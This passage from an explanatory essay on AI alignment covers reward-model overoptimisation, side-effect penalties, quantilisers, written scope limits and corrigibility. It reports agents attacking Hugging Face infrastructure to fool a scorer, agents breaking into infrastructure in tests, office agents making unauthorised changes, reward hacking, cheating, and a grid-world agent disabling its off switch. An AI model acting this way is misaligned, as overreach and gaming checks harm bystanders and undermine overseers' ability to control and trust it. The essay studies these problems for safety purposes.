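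This is a good reason not to assume that every failure reflects a plan. But an average over many tasks can hide a few coherent failures that do most of the harm. The Hugging Face attack was muddled in some ways, since the agents were trying to defeat a check that didn't exist and several wrecked their own runs. Yet hundreds of separate agents pursued the same aim for days and divided up the work, which is far from random behavior. Longer tasks seem to produce both incoherent and coherent failures, since OpenAI's agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned.

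### Are these exceptions?

Optimists can point out that most of these incidents happened in tests that gave agents hacking tasks, removed their safeguards and sometimes made honest success impossible. Renato Marinho, a security researcher, made this argument within days of OpenAI's disclosure and warned against concluding that disaster was imminent. In AISI's summer test, 112 of the 122 runs contained no unsanctioned action of this kind. AISI says the test conditions were unlike public use of these models, and it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

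In follow-up experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym again with the harness and standing instructions from its products, and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A separate model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that the same model can behave very differently when told to stay within bounds. Still, if a hundredfold reduction takes the rate from one in ten to one in a thousand, an agent that carries out a million equally tempting tasks will overreach about a thousand times, though most ordinary tasks are much less tempting than ExploitGym.

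The argument is weaker for the companies' own research. OpenAI acknowledges that training and testing often run without the safeguards it puts in its products, and developers use their newest and most capable models in this work first. The strongest models therefore ran without those protections, and the agents did real damage to a company that had no part in the test. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. The deleted database and the gym booking happened in ordinary use, but they did far less damage.

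The optimists' case depends heavily on developers learning from each failure. Sol's successor, Astra, did much better in OpenAI's tests. But in September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI caught the problem before release, as an optimist would hope, but it had spent the summer trying to fix much the same problem.

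## Do learned values hold up in situations nobody has met?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face correctly recognised the attack as unethical and joined in anyway. A more capable machine could also go wrong by misjudging a plan. It will consider plans that no human has thought of, but it will have learned what people accept from cases that people have written about or rated.

Suppose the hamburger machine finds a way to grow cattle without heads, which feel nothing and never stand up. If a country replaces its herds with ten million of these, does it still have cows? Hardly anyone has an opinion on this, and very little in a model's training data bears on it. A machine that scores plans with a learned judgement will still score this one, but its accuracy on familiar cases, such as laughing at job interviews, doesn't show whether that score is any good.

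Searching for the best plan makes the problem worse. The learned score of a plan $x$ is its true value plus an error:

$$\hat V(x)=V(x)+e(x).$$

In an invented example, the machine can choose among a million plans with true values between 0 and 40. The learned score is right for all but 100 of them, which it overrates by 50 points. A plan picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being overrated. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring plan is certain to get an overrated one, because even a worthless plan scores 50 with the error, and no accurately scored plan scores above 40.

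### A small, pale, stupid fellow

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, argued in 2026 that current AI lacks what he calls strong generalisation, the mix of abilities that lets people act sensibly in new situations without losing track of what they are trying to do. He thinks language models mostly recombine what they have read, and that engineers compensate with more data and carefully built harnesses.

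Armstrong thinks values are harder than beliefs to extend to new situations, because experiments can correct beliefs but not values. An AI may drop the concept "human" and predict the world in terms of atoms instead, but its values would still need something equivalent to that concept. He therefore expects learned values to fail in new situations by default, which would make a weak AI useless and a powerful one disastrous.

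On his account, people deal with a new case by noticing that it is unfamiliar, working out which features matter, and weighing those features to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the weighing, since they can draw on so much written philosophy. But the verdict depends on which features they start from. Someone can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal, by leaving out the features that matter most.

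Armstrong tested this with a variation on an old story. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, which he gave to Claude Fable 5, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the description and that it would be wrong to exclude him.

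Claude sided with the second listener. It also recognised the story about Plato, and said the first listener should have looked for a plucked bird instead of grabbing his neighbour.

This trick is clever but weak evidence, because Armstrong reports only one prompt, and "one of his fellows" would make most human readers picture a man too. He admits that the wording is misleading but says that this is the point, since future systems will be given some descriptions that are wrong by accident and others written to deceive them. One commenter objected that Diogenes's audience could see the bird, while the model had only a few words. At 16.6 bits a token, a five-token phrase carries at most 83 bits, far less than a glance at a picture. Armstrong replied that a better description of the scene would fix this example, but that descriptions of other situations will still go wrong. He compared this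 to self-driving cars, which in his view still need human oversight because they can't handle new situations consistently.

Another commenter thought people exaggerate how much worse language models are at generalising than humans. He also warned that a machine may extend its abilities to new situations without extending its values, and Armstrong strongly agreed. When someone asked how to verify that a machine's actions meet its moral goals, Armstrong said he hopes to build a system that handles human values at least as well as any person does, and that researchers can test and to some extent prove this. He hasn't published the details of the method. He also concedes that both sides can find strong support in the record, because AI systems keep getting better at any task that somebody turns into a benchmark but also keep running into new situations where they fail.

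### Anteater farms

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether we could give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, leaving aside whether it would want to follow them. He argues that it would have options that our concepts describe poorly or not at all. Since nobody can give an example of an option that humans could never have dreamed of, he writes short fictional memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with ant interests.

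In one memoir, people get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside ant colonies and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten a lot of ants. The usual cautionary tales about AI, such as the machine that turns everything into paperclips, involve results that people could have predicted. The ants could not have predicted the farms, and nobody could explain them to the ants afterwards.

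The ants might do better to allow only actions that they can recognise. In another memoir, people living under this rule steer infected ants away from the colony during a fungal epidemic, but they are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In a third memoir, people try to do whatever the ants would want if they understood what people understand. A council set up to determine these preferences decides, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel on spaceships at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand spaceships would no longer be much like an ant.

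The ants couldn't imagine the anteater farms, but they would recognise the harm at once, because anteaters eat them. People can likewise object to the results of a plan without understanding how it works. The spaceships are a harder case, because nothing an ant already wants counts for or against them. So the analogy supports Conitzer's claim much better when the question is how to make the best use of a superintelligence than when it is how to avoid being destroyed by one.

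Conitzer limits the claim to AI that is to us as we are to ants. He thinks less extreme systems could be dangerous in ways that present methods might address. The claim also assumes that some important things will always be beyond human understanding. Conitzer finds this likely and mentions quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century. But people have still learned quite a lot of physics, which ants can't do at all.

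### What happens when developers optimise a learned judge?

Researchers can use reward models to measure how well a learned judgement holds up when a language model is optimised against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for human raters, and its "gold" scores were treated as the truth. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, and then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

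They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier they have become. With $d$ as its square root, the gain in gold score closely followed

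$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

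The gold score can fall slowly after its peak. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so with invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the score peaks at about 1,400 answers and doesn't lose its whole gain until about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, because each step starts from where the last one ended.

Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow a bell curve, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

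$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold score. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, and the gold score never goes down. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the proxy saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

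The experiment leaves out two other problems. The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the experiment can't measure what happens when human raters misjudge what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and the researchers warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. By 2026 some models could at least try, as OpenAI's agents did when they spent days looking for ways to fool their scorer.

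### Do better models fix it?

Larger reward models did better in the 2022 experiments. $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger had little effect. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

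Developers can also train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits this method. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. It reports that developers can slow the decline by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback, but that each round helps less than the last.

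*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether increasing model size and improving the reward would together stop reward hacking in models that handle more than text. Each reduced it, and both together reduced it more. But the best combination, a model with 32 billion parameters, clean data and an improved reward, still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the average gain in true score, $\Delta$, can't exceed

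$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true scores, $K$ the cap on the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If developers raise $K$ much beyond $\log(pM)$, they optimize the proxy more strongly than its data justifies.

The logarithm makes progress very slow. The table is for $\sigma = p = 1$ and a $K$ large enough not to matter.

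| Comparisons | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 5.4 |
| 1 trillion | 7.5 |

A billion times as much data doesn't quite double the limit. The proof assumes each answer's value is independent of the others, much as Marklund and colleagues assume about outcomes, but real reward models can learn something about one answer from another. So Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the best gold score grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

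These experiments support the worry that a strong optimiser will find a learned judge's mistakes, but they don't show that the result is a catastrophe. The reward models scored the quality of answers, and over-optimising them produced worse answers. Nobody has run the same experiment on a judge trained only to recognise plans that would horrify almost everyone, which may be easier than scoring quality.

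### Faces without noses

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, argued in 2022 that value may not be as fragile as Yudkowsky had claimed. Someone who tried to define a human face by hand might forget the nose, and the result would look dreadful. But image models learned to produce convincing faces from photographs, although nobody gave them a list of parts. A machine that learns human values in the same way may not leave out boredom either.

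The usual reply is that an image model draws *typical* faces, whereas an optimiser would search for the image that scores highest as a face, which might not look like a face to us. Both may use the same learned concept, but the highest-scoring image need not resemble the training photographs as typical faces do.

It isn't obvious how to run this test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about the problem in late 2025 shortly before joining Anthropic, notes that if you ask a current model for the most cat-like image possible, you get a reasonable cat. Searching for the image that a network scores highest as a cat might give something different. He leans towards the search as the better test, because a model may not be able to produce that image on request, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. But he finds the question unclear, and nobody knows what a similar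 search of a human brain would find.

Grace's argument is strong against the idea that learned values will lack an entire component. Yudkowsky now seems to put less weight on that idea. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too crude for such a near miss to be likely. He expects an AI to learn parts of human values roughly right, but he expects the outcomes that score highest on them to be far from what anyone hoped. The example of image models generating faces doesn't resolve this worry. It is more reassuring about a machine that chooses among the kinds of plans people usually make, because such a machine uses its values much as an image model uses what it has learned about faces.

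### How human-like must a machine's motives be?

Carlsmith mainly asks whether an AI needs human-like motives to be safe. He uses "human-like" to mean built from human concepts, so a machine that wanted paperclips exactly as we understand them would count. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that training will give AIs strange drives that lead them to prefer a world worthless to us, and that a superintelligence will be able to create that world.

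Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that a machine which optimises the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong values will produce something worthless. But he denies that we need to build such a machine. Developers could aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, without seizing power, resisting shutdown or otherwise going rogue. The motives that matter most for this are about the AI's own actions. For example, an honest AI would check whether what it is about to do is a lie, rather than try to minimise the number of lies in the universe.

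He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The two concepts will differ somewhere, but the second AI won't necessarily lie in the cases that matter, much less lie to take over the world. Two honest people also disagree about odd hypothetical cases, and we can still trust both. Image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, yet many are reliable enough to use on new pictures.

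Recognising a cat takes a less exact concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith hopes an AI will use its concept of going rogue in the first way, to recognise and reject bad plans. He says people have argued, though not very thoroughly, that small errors in an AI's long-term aims lead to worthless outcomes. He hasn't seen a similar argument that small errors in its reasons for refusing to go rogue lead to disaster.

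A filter still comes under some pressure if a strong optimiser proposes the plans. Suppose that 1,000 monstrous plans would each yield more hamburgers than any decent one, and that the filter independently catches each of them 99.9% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%,$$

and the optimiser will choose it. With only ten monstrous plans, the chance is about 1%. Carlsmith recognises this problem. If an AI has a great many ways to take over, blocking some of them only leads it to the nearest one that is still open. He is therefore more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which would have fewer such options.

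The filter's mistakes may also be correlated. If it has never learned to recognise a certain kind of harm, it may pass every plan that would cause that harm, and then even ten plans would be too many.

Carlsmith finds it encouraging that current models behave fairly well in situations they weren't trained for. He argues that anyone who learns from the models' failures should also learn from their successes. He also noted that when models behaved badly, they mostly pursued goals people could understand, such as finishing a task. The attack on Hugging Face the following summer fits this description, but it shows that a model can do serious damage in a new situation without an alien goal. Carlsmith says that relying on strange, poorly understood drives in machines cleverer than us would be extremely dangerous, and that we should try hard to avoid having to do it.

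### Two meanings of "human values"

People in this dispute use "human values" to mean two different things. One is what people say when asked, which the surveys of everyday norms measure. The other is what people would endorse if they knew far more and had thought about it for a very long time. Yudkowsky means the second when he describes an AI that wants exactly what we would want on reflection, so that we could let it run the future even if we had no power to correct it. The claims that human values are easy for machines to learn are much better supported under the first meaning.

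| Claim | What people say when asked | What they would endorse after long reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Models already know it | Mostly true for familiar cases, less so for differences between cultures | Nobody has the right answers to compare with |
| It is short to state, given a model | Probably | The wording is short, but nobody can check what the model makes of it |
| A modest number of examples can teach it | Plausible, for cases like the examples | Nobody can label the examples |

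The second meaning may not refer to one thing. Two people could reflect for a thousand years and end up further apart, and one person's conclusions might depend on the order in which they read the same books. Conitzer adds that if there are moral facts, a superintelligence may be better than we are at finding them, but we might not like what it finds. He asks whether we would go along with it if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards.

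Almost everyone would object to the hamburger machine's plan today, and no amount of reflection seems likely to change their minds, so preventing it doesn't require an answer to any of these questions. The same is true of most of the disasters people fear from AI.

The first meaning needs a small correction, because what people say depends on what they have heard. A machine could get a majority to support its plan by describing it as a programme to improve the efficiency of cattle farming. The first meaning should therefore refer to what people would say if they understood what the plan would do to them and to the things they care about. This brings it only slightly closer to the second meaning. An ant would have to understand that anteaters are coming, but would not need to understand farming.

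People who understood the headless cattle proposal might be disgusted, relieved that nothing suffers, or unsure, so a machine that goes by ordinary values has no settled answer to follow. People could still try the idea on one farm and give it up if they came to hate it. But a machine that replaced every herd in the world at once, and kept no ordinary cattle to breed from, would need to know in advance what people would think after living with the result. The second meaning therefore matters most for irreversible decisions, and a machine with permanent control of the future would make all of those decisions.

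## What could keep a capable machine from overreaching?

Learned values are hardest to trust with irreversible decisions, because people who come to hate the results can't undo them. Several proposals are meant to make a machine cautious about such decisions even when its objective leaves something out. They change what the machine aims at, so they don't rely on guards or monitoring.

### Penalties for side effects

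A designer can't list everything the hamburger machine must not damage, but could penalise it for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the aim with a vase and an omelette. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase at the cost of a few seconds, but nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid both. They subtract a penalty from the reward at each step instead:

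$$r-\beta\,d(s;s').$$

Here $s$ is the state the machine has brought about, $s'$ is a baseline state to compare it with, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

Their measure of $d$ is called *relative reachability*. It is the average loss of access to all the possible states $x$:

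$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\{R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\}.$$

In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the machine can still get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. A cruder penalty would depend only on whether the machine can return to the baseline. The penalty would then be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since either makes a return impossible.

How well this protects cows depends on how the designers describe the possible states. The table gives $d$ after the machine kills some cows in a herd of ten, assuming it could have reached every state on the designers' list if it had left the herd alone.

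| What the designers count as a state | One killed | Eight killed | All ten killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cows are alive, with no breeding | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| How many cows are alive, with no breeding | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| How many cows are alive, with breeding | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

In the first row, any given cow is alive in half of the possible states, so the first death adds as much penalty as the other nine together. A $\beta$ low enough to allow one dead cow would therefore allow ten. In the last row, the machine can kill eight without penalty as long as it keeps a cow and a bull, because it could breed the others back. The penalty also never exceeds $\beta$ per step, so enough hamburgers will always outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. That would help, but somebody would have to tell the machine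 what people care about, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) replaced the list of states with a list of other goals. Their method penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. The goals can be random, and in their tests as few as five were enough. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so the agent doesn't need to know which goal its designers had in mind.

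Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A hamburger machine that bought up farmland and built factories would become better able to pursue almost any goal, and would be penalised for it. The method therefore directly discourages the gathering of power that the theory of instrumental goals predicts.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can create new problems. If the baseline is the machine's starting state, the machine has a reason to prevent irreversible changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a *grid world*, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. A conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi would be irreversible. A hamburger machine with this baseline might stop a farmer's old cow from dying.

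Another possible baseline is the world as it would have been if the machine had never acted. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. It then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, a machine that had cured a herd of a fatal disease would have a reason to kill the herd afterwards.

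The *stepwise* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so each change incurs only one penalty. However, doing nothing can itself cause harm, as when a driver on a winding road stops steering and crashes. Spilling coffee on the seats does no extra harm compared with a crash, so the penalty wouldn't discourage it.

Attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline passed all five of Turner and colleagues' grid-world tests, while an agent with no penalty failed three. Relative reachability, in its original form, failed two. Its agent put the vase back on the belt in one test and disabled its off switch in the other, because staying on doesn't reduce what an agent can reach. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass if it used their baseline and also penalized gains in what the agent could reach. Their method failed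 the off-switch test when the agent had no model of its surroundings and looked only one step ahead.

These worlds had only a handful of squares. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The paper said that both penalties needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. About six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported that, on four SafeLife tasks, a penalty based on a single random goal let the agent finish its task and avoid many side effects with modest overhead.

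A penalty on change can also block changes that people want. In the 2019 grid worlds, reaching the target ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any other goal. Finishing therefore triggered the full penalty and left a reward of $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. At the usual weight of 0.67 the agent still gained 0.33, but at weights above 1 it never finished. A vaccine that saved the world's cattle from a plague would also change in many ways what a machine could do. Designers can lower the weight to allow the vaccine, but this would also allow harmful changes of the same size.

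### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can compute which states a language-model agent could reach from the middle of an office task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner's penalty but use scores from other models. The agent proposes several actions, and each overseer $i$ gives each action $a$ a score $q_i(a)$. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

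$$U(a)-\lambda\sum_i|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)|,$$

where $U(a)$ is the agent's own score and $a_0$ is a cautious default. The weight $\lambda$ rises after each violation and falls slightly after each clean step. With a target of 15% violations and the step size they used, one violation raises it by 0.085, and a clean step lowers it by 0.015.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged one concern, such as honesty or harm. In one game, the 15% target cut avoidable violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7%, and the average reward stayed about the same, at 55.5 compared with 54.0. Stricter limits lowered the reward. A 5% target cut violations to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 for always choosing the least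 harmful action.

This is good evidence that a penalty can work on a language-model agent, but this penalty is very different from a measure of impact. The overseers apply ordinary values, and another copy of Sonnet chose the default by picking the action with the fewest violations. The method therefore needs a model that can already tell which option is safest. It also learns from its mistakes, so it doesn't help if the first mistake is catastrophic, such as taking every cow apart. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method controls a long-run rate of violations and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

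### Choosing at random from good plans

A machine could also search less hard for the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a *quantiliser* that does this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a trusted source of plans, such as a record of how butchers and cooks fill their orders. It ranks the plans the source might produce, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of those with probability proportional to how often the source would produce it.

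If the source produces plan $x$ with probability $P_0(x)$, the quantiliser picks it with probability

$$P_q(x)\le\frac{P_0(x)}{q}.$$

Suppose one plan in a million from the source is catastrophic and $q$ is 0.01. The quantiliser's risk of choosing a catastrophic plan is then at most one in 10,000, reached only if every catastrophic plan ranks in the best hundredth. A maximiser always chooses a catastrophic plan if that plan scores highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, compares using a quantiliser to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The apple you pick is probably fine, even if you can't vouch for any particular one.

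The hamburger quantiliser would probably run a very efficient meat plant. It would kill many cattle, as butchers do, but it would rarely choose a plan to slaughter every cow, because cooks and butchers almost never come up with such plans.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted source would come from. A pretrained language model is an obvious candidate because it imitates how people do things, but it also imitates villains, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand bad examples can make it much more villainous. Checking the source is laborious. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is catastrophic, someone would have to examine about three million plans and find no catastrophes, and be able to recognise a catastrophe from reading the plan.

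The bound also gets weaker with repeated use. At a risk of one in 10,000 per choice, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 independent choices is about 63%. An agent that makes a choice every ten seconds would make that many in about 28 hours. Choosing each step of a plan separately is worse, because each step can multiply the probability of a sequence by up to a hundred. If the source would follow some three-step plan once in a billion times, the quantiliser could follow it once in a thousand. Designers can avoid this by having the quantiliser choose a complete plan at the start, but that plan would have to specify in advance how the machine will respond to whatever happens.

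The limit applies to brilliant plans as well as terrible ones. If the source would produce a cure for a disease only once in a million times, the quantiliser will choose it at most once in 10,000. Lowering $q$ to one in a million would let the quantiliser choose the cure every time, but would remove all protection against an equally rare catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilisers would lose too much performance to be a worthwhile safety measure. It also describes training that ignores everything after a short time limit, so the machine gets no reward for schemes that produce results later. A hamburger machine trained this way would gain nothing from buying up pasture this year to control the beef supply in ten years.

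Best-of-$n$ sampling, which developers already use, approximates a quantiliser. A catastrophic plan can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ sampled answers, so with $n=100$ the risk is again at most about one in 10,000. The method doesn't prevent common errors in the scoring, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses.

More cautious selection methods can help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that a pessimistic selection method does not get worse as $n$ grows. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that ordinary selection improved and then declined with more samples, while its cautious version kept improving. Much of this research, like that of Gao and colleagues, attributes the decline to unfamiliar answers. A machine built to be cautious about such answers would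 discount a high score for a plan as strange as dismantling the world's cattle.

Results with robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Without selection, they completed the task safely 43.8% of the time. Choosing among 75 candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised this by about eight or nine percentage points at good settings. Making the choice much more random removed most of the gain, and no single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

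### Written limits and clarifying questions

A developer can also tell a model in plain words not to acquire money, access or computing power that its task doesn't need. The Outcome Pump couldn't have followed such a rule unless somebody had defined "need". Without further help, a language model can infer roughly what a hamburger order needs and that this doesn't include all the cattle in Wales. It can also request clarification when an order is unclear.

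*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how well this works with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised, and a program checked every change the agent made. When a user wanted to reply to a client's complaint, four of the eleven models also added a comment to an internal ticket about it. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

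Models overstepped most often when requests were unclear. For example, a user might ask to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two with that subject. Every model was instructed to ask a short question in such cases instead of guessing, but the models made unauthorised changes 38.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% on the other tasks.

The researchers then tried two stronger written policies on 115 of the harder tasks. One required the agent to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. The other required it to list its intended changes before making them. The table shows the share of runs with unauthorised changes, then the share that met the user's goal.

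| Model | Usual instructions | Ask first | List changes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3%, 95.7% | 5.2%, 79.1% | 13.0%, 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2%, 93.9% | 12.2%, 80.0% | 20.0%, 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3%, 97.4% | 7.0%, 84.3% | 13.0%, 95.7% |

Asking first cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered measured task success by 13 to 17 points overall. The benchmark automatically counts the goal as met in unclear tasks, so the whole loss comes from the 70 clear tasks, where success fell by 21 to 27 points. However, the test ends when the agent asks a question, and an agent that stopped to ask might well have finished the job after a one-word answer. The main drawback is probably the interruptions rather than unfinished work. If an agent interrupts too often, people may start approving its requests without reading them.

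Listing the changes had a smaller downside, but it clearly reduced unauthorised changes only for Qwen. This is the study's closest test of whether an agent does better when it judges its plan before acting, but it is a weak test because an agent can list its changes accurately without considering whether anyone would object to them.

The offences were also fairly small, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much harm they would do. About half were visible outside the organisation. The results do show that a few sentences can make an agent much more careful, as when an instruction not to cheat cut Claude Opus 4.7's cheating by almost three quarters. Some misconduct remained in both cases.

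Knowing what an action does may not be enough to make a model ask before taking it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small agents on the effects of their tools, but none of the versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a new task left this unclear. Other researchers have traced guessing instead of asking to pretraining, which teaches a model to fill gaps in a text, and have found that models need examples of people asking for clarification.

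An ask-first rule would make the hamburger machine get permission before it touched a herd that nobody had mentioned. But the machine would also word the request. If it put enough weight on making hamburgers, it could request permission to "improve the use of existing livestock", and a busy user might agree.

### Can a model learn restraint from text?

In the 2023 dispute over GPT-4, Yudkowsky argued against using a model's knowledge of human morality to direct a superintelligence. He would rather give it aims such as low impact, limited optimisation and *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He said that these aims aren't part of everyday human life, and that training data doesn't contain them because humans don't have those values.

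One reply was that people constantly write about both low impact and correction. On this view, corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say", and a developer could use the model's existing concept to define the aim, at least roughly. The person who replied thought the more important question was how reliable that knowledge would remain as the model kept learning and met new situations.

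The reply is convincing about low impact in ordinary work. A plumber who comes to fix a tap shouldn't remodel the kitchen, and house-sitters know to leave a place as they found it. People largely agree about where such limits lie. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three annotators judged 106 changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. There was a clear majority judgment on 78 of the changes, and it matched the benchmark's on 72 of those. The other 28 had no clear majority, so the concept is unclear in some cases, as most everyday concepts are.

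The everyday concept of low impact differs from the technical one, however. People praise doctors who wipe out a disease, although few actions change the world more. They object mostly to change that is unwanted or that somebody had no right to make, so a model that learns this concept has learned part of ordinary values. This makes the concept more useful than relative reachability, which doesn't distinguish a vaccine from a plague. But it can therefore fail in the same unfamiliar cases as the rest of the model's values, and Yudkowsky wanted low impact partly to protect against such failures.

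His argument is stronger for corrigibility. Human writing has many employees who take orders and apprentices who accept criticism, but few people who would calmly let someone else rewrite their values or switch them off for good. A model can learn what corrigibility means, if only because researchers have published so much about it. But most of the characters it could imitate would resist, so developers will probably have to train this restraint deliberately. They can write the examples themselves, using the model's understanding of the concept. They would then need to test whether the model still accepts correction when it is halfway through a task and would lose the reward by stopping.
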